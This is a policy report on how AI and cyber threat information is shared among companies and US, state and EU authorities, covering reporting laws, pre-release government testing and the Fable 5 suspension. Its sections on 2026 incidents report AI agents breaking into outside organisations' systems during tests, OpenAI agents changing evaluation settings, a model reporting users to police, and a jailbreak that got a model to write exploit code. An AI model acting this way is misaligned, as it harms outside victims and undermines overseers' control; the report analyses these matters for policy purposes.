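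The House included an extension through 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill, which it passed in July. In November, 35 industry groups asked negotiators to keep it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). *So much to do, so little time* (Jewish Insider, 2026) reported that lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over its cost and the war with Iran. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package of government funding and possibly the defence bill, but negotiations were still under way (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). With about a week left, companies could not count on either the long extension or another short one. Republicans lose control of the Senate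 in January, so Paul will no longer chair the committee, though a single senator can still slow a bill down.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much the law matters. When the first began, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that companies might share less. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Daniel mostly sees companies that already share, whose working habits and contracts would survive a short gap. Any damage is more likely among companies that never joined, which nobody is counting.

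### What the audits found

The figures below on participants and traffic in Automated Indicator Sharing come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The totals include indicators and defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared (millions) |
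|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The volume of shared items barely tracked participation. Participation halved in 2021, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. In 2022 participation fell only slightly, but the volume collapsed, mainly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped contributing. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns.

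The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one, more than 4 million in each. Without it, the year's total would have been below 2.3 million. The total appears to add the two collections together, which would count any item sent to both twice.

None of these figures show whether the warnings stopped any attacks. The auditors asked 135 participants what they thought of the service, and only ten replied, all from the private sector. Those ten found it useful, but people who had given up on the service had little reason to answer. In an earlier audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) found that the numbers of participants and indicators had grown but that there had been limited progress on quality. It reached much the same conclusion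 in another earlier audit, in 2022. The service costs about $1 million a month.

CISA says it gave priority to speed in the early days, when many organisations had few other sources of threat intelligence. It says commercial products now meet most of their needs, and users want context and precision more than volume. For example, by the time the water utility's warning reaches the hospital, it may be only an address to block, with nothing about who is behind the attack or whether hospitals are a target. CISA has been planning a new platform that would add more of this context.

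The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy researchers, concludes from the audits that the programme failed and never produced more sharing. But *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the law's policies had helped sharing. Both could be right, because the law also covers sharing outside the automated service, and the table doesn't count that sharing. The case against the law is weaker than the case against the service, because inspectors general from seven departments and offices found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, with staff also using email, written reports, websites and meetings. Two of those bodies, the Treasury and ODNI, received no indicators through the automated service.

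The inspectors general also found no harm to privacy, one of Congress's main worries in 2015, and no cases in which the federal bodies they examined had shared unrelated personal information.

### Extending the system to AI

The 2015 law does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, lists better sharing of threat information among 16 options for policymakers. The experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders. According to Bureaucracy Times, they also thought uncertainty about liability made companies reluctant to share what they knew about AI tools. GAO did not measure how much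 information companies were holding back.

AI may make simple indicators less useful. GAO cites a case from June 2026 in which an attacker set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and find ways past them. If AI makes it easy to produce a new version of a malicious file for every target, the old file's fingerprint will protect very few people. A description of the attacker's method would stay useful for longer, but a person or a capable AI system has to interpret it.

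CISA had begun adapting its procedures to AI in January 2025 with its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily report attacks involving AI systems. The playbook came out of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which CISA and technology companies plan for attacks together. It relies on the 2015 law for legal protection, so a lapse in the law weakens the playbook too.

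In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed an AI-ISAC. Homeland Security would lead it, working with the national cyber director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Critics object that the existing ISACs could do the job. A bank that suffers an AI-powered attack can already report it to its own industry's ISAC, which can judge what the attack means for other banks. A second centre would compete for the same reports and the same few experts. The better argument for an AI-ISAC concerns attacks on the models themselves. If someone tampers with a model that banks, hospitals and utilities all use, each industry's ISAC might see only a few odd incidents. But that argument supports a small team linking the existing centres as much as it supports a new centre.

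Companies also need somewhere to discuss plans and weaknesses that don't fit into an indicator. From 2006 they had the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which let industry representatives meet officials as a group without following the usual open-meeting rules. Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025, and the law on indicators was no substitute for it. CIPAC's replacement is a body called ANCHOR-CI.

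The Treasury has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies work together to find and patch software flaws quickly. In July 2026, industry associations told House leaders that the administration regarded the 2015 law's protections as essential to Gold Eagle. The associations were lobbying for the law's renewal, but their concern is plausible. A company that reports a flaw in its own product reveals more than a victim that reports a hostile server, and attackers could use a leaked list of unpatched flaws.

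Such a list is safest when the flaws on it are fixed quickly. That June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with testing AI models before release and also told CISA to speed up the defence of civilian agencies. CISA soon gave those agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, but it cannot impose that deadline on private companies.

Members of the president's AI task force met on 12 November to discuss, among other things, how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law, then a month from expiring, was meant to solve largely the same problem. According to CNA's report of the meeting, AI companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. Legal protection makes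 disclosure safer for a company, but the company may still prefer to keep an embarrassing failure secret.

### From cyberattacks to rarer dangers

A DNA synthesis company with a suspicious order could use an intermediary that its competitors trust, an agreed format, anonymity, and legal protection set up in advance, much as the water utility could. The 2015 law would help it little, because an indicator has to concern a threat to computer systems. An AI company that catches a user trying to get past its model's refusals on pathogen questions is in a slightly better position, because the prompts might count as a method of defeating a security control. But the law probably would not cover the more important fact, that the user seems to want a pathogen.

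Cyber defenders also see so many attacks that they can learn which signs and sources to trust, and mistakes usually do little harm. If the hospital blocks a harmless server, somebody complains and the staff unblock it. There are few past cases of engineered pandemics to learn from, and a false alarm could shut a laboratory or lead police to an innocent scientist. Reviewers would need to check each warning before anyone acted on it, which takes time and requires access to whatever else the agencies know.

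The cyber system also works partly because an attack on one target, such as the utility, can make the next, such as the hospital, safer. With a pathogen that spreads quickly, the first outbreak may already be the catastrophe, and nobody can vaccinate a population in three days. Useful warnings would have to come earlier, from suspicious purchases, failed attempts and newly discovered gaps in the defences. Some of these warnings would be dangerous to circulate. The address of a hostile server is of little use to another attacker, but an account of how someone got a toxin past DNA screening could serve as instructions, so sending it automatically to everyone who had signed the terms of use would be reckless.

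## What do AI companies tell one another, and what must they report to governments?

Six American AI companies set up a private channel in March 2025 for warnings they would not want to send to everyone. It is voluntary and runs through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. California and the European Union require AI companies to report certain serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. Both kinds of channel were tested in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

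### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Experts and lawyers from the companies spent about a year settling what competitors could tell one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six companies signed the agreement. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members, so a warning about a weakness common to all frontier models would reach only some of the companies that need to fix it.

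The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the models, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously. Warnings about capabilities matter most for existential risk, but they are probably the hardest to share, because a company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability also reveals how far its research has got.

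The agreement permits members to use shared information in nine ways, all for safety or security, as the Frontier Model Forum explained in May 2026. For example, if one member finds a way of phrasing pathogen questions that gets past its model's refusals, it can send the prompts to the other five. They can then try the prompts on their own models, train those models to refuse, and set their monitoring systems to catch anyone else who uses the trick. Other permitted uses include safety research, planning for incidents and writing internal policies. Building a better product is not a permitted use. That limit is easier to enforce for a list of prompts than for news of a rival's breakthrough, which the recipient's managers can hardly forget when they plan their own research.

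The narrow scope and the limits on use also serve as antitrust safeguards, the only ones outsiders can see. Competitors who discussed prices or agreed on release dates could be breaking antitrust law, and the 2015 sharing law's antitrust protection covers cyber threats, not a model's knowledge of pathogens. The Forum has built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange within antitrust law and protect trade secrets, but it has not explained how they work. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress that June for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share. The companies had signed the agreement more than a year earlier, so their own safeguards had evidently not removed their uncertainty about the law.

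The Forum has not published the agreement. A comment on an online discussion site, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the agreement is enforced. *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

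### What the first year produced

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to give a wider group access to some material that was too hazardous to publish. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

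It gave no examples of those improvements and did not report how many warnings had been shared, who had sent them or how quickly the others had acted. Auditors of CISA's automated service for cyber threats could show that one participant supplied most of the traffic in 2024, but outsiders could not tell whether one of the six AI companies was doing nearly all the sharing.

The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, or copying a model by using its answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised copying. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The work has a safety rationale, since Meserole notes that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. But US officials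 also estimate that the copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Because the companies share this commercial interest, their cooperation is weak evidence that any of them would report a failure that embarrassed only itself.

In November 2026, the Forum published a more public result, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. When the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models that June, the two sides disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was and had no common scale for settling the disagreement. The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and has not yet established whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

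No government is a party to the agreement. The Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with governments, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to do so. Some members have separate voluntary arrangements with the US government, chiefly through CAISI, its AI testing office. Meserole told Congress that strengthening such existing channels would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions.

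### What companies must report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought its definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives the same starting date for Illinois's SB 315, although some of that law's duties begin in 2028. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025).

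| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
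| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened | Under a voluntary code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California | No separate rule |
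| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
| Is it confidential? | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Covered by the Act's general confidentiality rules |
| May it go to security agencies? | Yes, officials may send it to the federal government | Yes, officials may send it to other government bodies | Yes, officials may send it to the federal government | The incident rules provide no specific route |

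The state entries come from the laws themselves: SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack; New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The definitions for SB 53 come from a California State Assembly analysis. The European deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

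The states set a high threshold for reporting. They define a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, must be reported only if it causes death or injury. A foreign spy service could therefore copy an American frontier model without the developer having to tell any of the three states, although an intelligence agency would want to know at once. The EU's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches looks more likely to cover such a theft.

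A report sent to a state may never reach the federal government. All three laws allow officials to pass reports to federal bodies, but none requires it or names an agency to receive them. Staff at an emergency or financial services office would have to recognise that a report mattered to national security, probably without seeing any of the intelligence that would make it stand out. California and Illinois also tell officials to consider the risks to trade secrets and national security before forwarding a report.

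Another provision of the state laws could matter more for early warning. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send officials confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. In New York and Illinois, these are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. The summaries are required even if nothing has gone wrong, and companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them.

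### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. It published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) in September.

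Meta and Google confirmed similar events. The public learned of Meta's in August through CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and of Google's in September through The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Government staff knew of a separate case directly, because the UK AI Security Institute was running the July test in which a Claude model attacked a real software project. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) in October.

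So the public learned of these events from the companies, outside investigators and journalists, in many cases weeks or months late, as CNA noted.

The Forum's channel would have suited these incidents well, because they involved a dangerous capability and revealed weaknesses in how companies isolate their tests, which the other members could have checked for. Members may have used the channel to warn one another in private. Four of the six made disclosures within about two months, but the dates don't show whether early warnings failed to spread or OpenAI's case prompted the others to search their records and find incidents that had already happened.

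California's law probably did not require reports of these incidents. None is known to have killed or injured anyone or caused damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so only the provision on models that deceive their developers could apply. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), describes five agents running commands on its research computers and changing evaluation settings. It is debatable whether this was deception and whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The law also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the company running it.

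Such reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders would learn of one only if the company or an official chose to mention it. On 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish its first summary of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but the information will be anonymised and combined. So few companies are involved that readers may still be able to guess which ones it describes.

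The July break-in came just before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

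### When candour becomes costly

The Frontier Model Forum would limit mandatory reporting to clearly defined, serious incidents and leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels, because it expects broad reporting duties to discourage voluntary sharing. It also wants the companies required to report to help write the definitions, which should be specific enough that companies all interpret them the same way.

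The three state laws already come close to this, since their definitions are narrow and their reports are confidential. The break-ins show the weakness of this arrangement. Most were near misses of the kind the Forum would leave to voluntary sharing, and companies had obvious reasons to keep quiet about them.

Egan and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security in November 2025, argue that voluntary sharing breaks down when disclosing a problem makes a company look worse than competitors that stay silent. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when told in tests to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. The company, which had looked for this behaviour first, attracted criticism, but later tests found that several other leading models sometimes did the same.

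They also found that cooperation with the government was uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave official testers early access to their models, while Google's and xAI's latest model documentation did not mention sharing information with the government. Google and xAI have since signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department. But such agreements are voluntary, and Egan and colleagues want the White House science office to plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case the agreements prove inadequate.

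Egan and colleagues cite a case in which lawyers reportedly advised a frontier developer against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might create legal liability or invite regulation. They argue that this shows why the government can't rely on goodwill. The case also supports the Forum's warning that companies withhold information when they fear how officials or courts will use it.

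Companies have more to fear since California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The attack had an outside victim that could have spoken up whatever OpenAI did, so the suit is not simply a punishment for candour. It is more likely to affect what companies disclose about failures that nobody outside has noticed. The European Commission maintains that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that this will hold in practice.

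Compulsory reporting would remove one of the disadvantages of reporting that Egan and colleagues describe. If every developer has to report the same kind of event, the one that reports looks no worse than the others, and confidentiality limits the bad publicity. Compulsory reporting does much less to reduce legal exposure. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives the incident reports and is the only official who can sue for penalties under the law, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's office must consider sending reports to its Attorney General, who has the same power. The three states' reporting sections don't stop officials from using a report against the company that filed it, so they lack the firewall that Hersman proposes for AI companies.

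The regular summaries of internal risk avoid part of this problem. Every large developer has to send them, so sending one does not suggest that anything has gone wrong. But each summary covers only the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company that regarded an agent's escape as a minor testing error could leave it out.

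## What do US security agencies learn about an AI model before its release?

A company's report on its own model contains only what the company looked for and chose to include. Since 2024, several American developers have let government staff test models before release, so the staff can look for other things. The testing began in the Commerce Department, and the intelligence agencies took part as guests. In June 2026, President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role. Ten days later, his administration used export-control law to stop a model that was already on the market.

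### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Their government counterpart was the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025.

The security agencies joined the work that November through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, who came from the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and assess risks together, and to attack models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming). Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as well as hacking. A weapons laboratory can't tell a company which answers about bomb design would be dangerous, but its experts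 can judge a model's answers themselves on a government taskforce. TRAINS continued after the change of administration, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The White House had until then favoured rapid innovation without guardrails, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the announcement a sharp change.

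By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers learn little about whether it could. Without the refusals, they can measure what someone could learn from the model by stealing it or breaking its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI did not break the total down by company or subject, or say how often a result led a developer to change a model.

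Even thorough testing can underestimate what a model can do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers admit to relying on harmless stand-ins for real attacks. Scores also vary with the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group in late 2025 added its own scaffolding to a commercially available model and automated most of an operation against about 30 targets. Tests of the model without that scaffolding might have missed the danger.

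By the spring of 2026 the intelligence agencies wanted a larger role in evaluating AI models. The Washington Post reported that they were at odds with the Commerce Department over who should do the evaluations (cited in Nextgov/FCW, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyber defence, but he also wanted a role for Commerce (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

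### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump settled the argument largely in the NSA's favour on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

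The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners, who use the early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The framework must cover confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks.

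Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, although Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) described them as a period before publication. RUSI calls the government's access before those partners a "preview before the preview". If a developer planned to give a covered model to a few banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

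An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period also gives testers who find a serious problem in the fourth week little time to investigate it before the planned release.

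The order is narrower than CAISI's work because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, so the security agencies would have to learn about that model through CAISI and TRAINS. The gap is smaller in practice because the most capable models tend to be good at both.

The order's section on model testing does not authorise a compulsory licence, permit or preclearance for new models, though officials keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, also warned that companies can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label, because the NSA decides which models are covered using a test that companies can neither see nor contest. He is right about released models, but a developer can at least postpone the label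 by keeping an unreleased model to itself, since the NSA can hardly test a model it doesn't have.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that officials reviewed the framework with several companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it.

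There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a public threshold would show adversaries which abilities worry the United States and let a developer tune a model to score just below it. But the order does not make the framework itself classified, and a company would most want to read the rules on confidentiality and leaks before handing over its most valuable property. An official told Axios only that being unclassified did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme. Those firms could easily include a small developer that made an unexpected advance.

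The White House also left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The exclusion fits its wider policy. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants the world to adopt American open-source AI. But testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, while a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers.

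Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* said "access" could mean, for example, using a model through the company's service, running a copy on a government system or using a model to test the security of classified networks. An agency learns much less about a model's dangers from using a commercial service than from testing a copy without safeguards. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, so his remarks do not show that the new programme was working.

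CAISI may have been losing its freedom to publish while the NSA was gaining access. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the White House was reining in CAISI. Republican senator Ted Budd responded to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd supported cooperation between CAISI and the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He cited its work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, work that had helped American businesses decide what to avoid.

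### What NSPM-11 offers and what it threatens

Pre-release testing mostly sends information from companies to the government. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, could send some information the other way. It required the NSA director, the Director of National Intelligence and the defence and energy secretaries to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, protection for data centres and research that companies can't do alone.

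Some of this information would be hard for a company to get otherwise. If a foreign spy service tried to place an engineer at an AI developer, the company could check the applicant's references, but it might need an intelligence agency to tell it that a previous employer was a front. Even with an agency's help, this vetting is not a security clearance.

The partnerships are meant to protect American AI from threats such as theft and distillation. An agency could therefore fulfil the memorandum by warning a company about hackers trying to steal its models, without mentioning a group trying to use those models to make a weapon. The memorandum permits agencies to share intelligence about such groups, as Hersman recommends, but doesn't require them to.

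NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts for national security systems, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

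An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, on grounds that include testing arrangements and threat intelligence sharing. Whoever drafted the clause evidently foresaw that a contract dispute could cut off warnings. But the waiver is weak protection, because an agency head can refuse it and a company whose waiver is about to expire has a reason to avoid reporting bad news.

Anthropic was the obvious company the clause might apply to. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its systems for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign threats. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. A federal judge temporarily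 blocked parts of the government's action, and the dispute was still going on in late August.

Some channels stayed open despite the quarrel. A spokesperson confirmed in May that Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI was continuing. The NSA obtained its own exceptions and by August was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was using the model to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

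The NSA has to judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous, but it may also want to use the model for hacking. An agency in that position might welcome a delay in a powerful model's release to others. The framework's rules on how the government may use a model are meant to address this conflict, but they aren't public.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public and used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that looked like hacking. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards.

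Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

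The officials who issued the order had a real example of a jailbreak, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Amazon's findings had convinced them that jailbreaks exposing Fable 5's more dangerous abilities would soon follow. Their letter to Anthropic did not give details of the concern, and they offered only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

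Anthropic responded on 12 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other available models had the same level of ability on these tasks. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it had tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, even with Fable 5 withdrawn, attackers could have used other models to do everything described in Amazon's report.

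This evidence comes from the company that wanted its product back, although CyberScoop also found the reported abilities unremarkable. The evidence would not settle the matter if officials also had secret intelligence, such as a report that a hostile group was already developing the technique into something broader, but there is no public sign that they did.

The parties needed to resolve the question were already in contact. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks. CAISI had a testing agreement with Anthropic and is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. It is unclear whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick consulted CAISI before sending the letter.

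No agreed procedure existed for checking a warning before someone acted on it. Officials could have sent Amazon's prompts to both Anthropic and CAISI, asked them to try the prompts on older models, and shown Lutnick the results. That would probably have taken a few days at most. If officials thought that was too long to wait, they could have asked Anthropic to block the technique in the meantime.

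Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to block a model. Every company's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying that standard across the industry would block almost all new models.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day.

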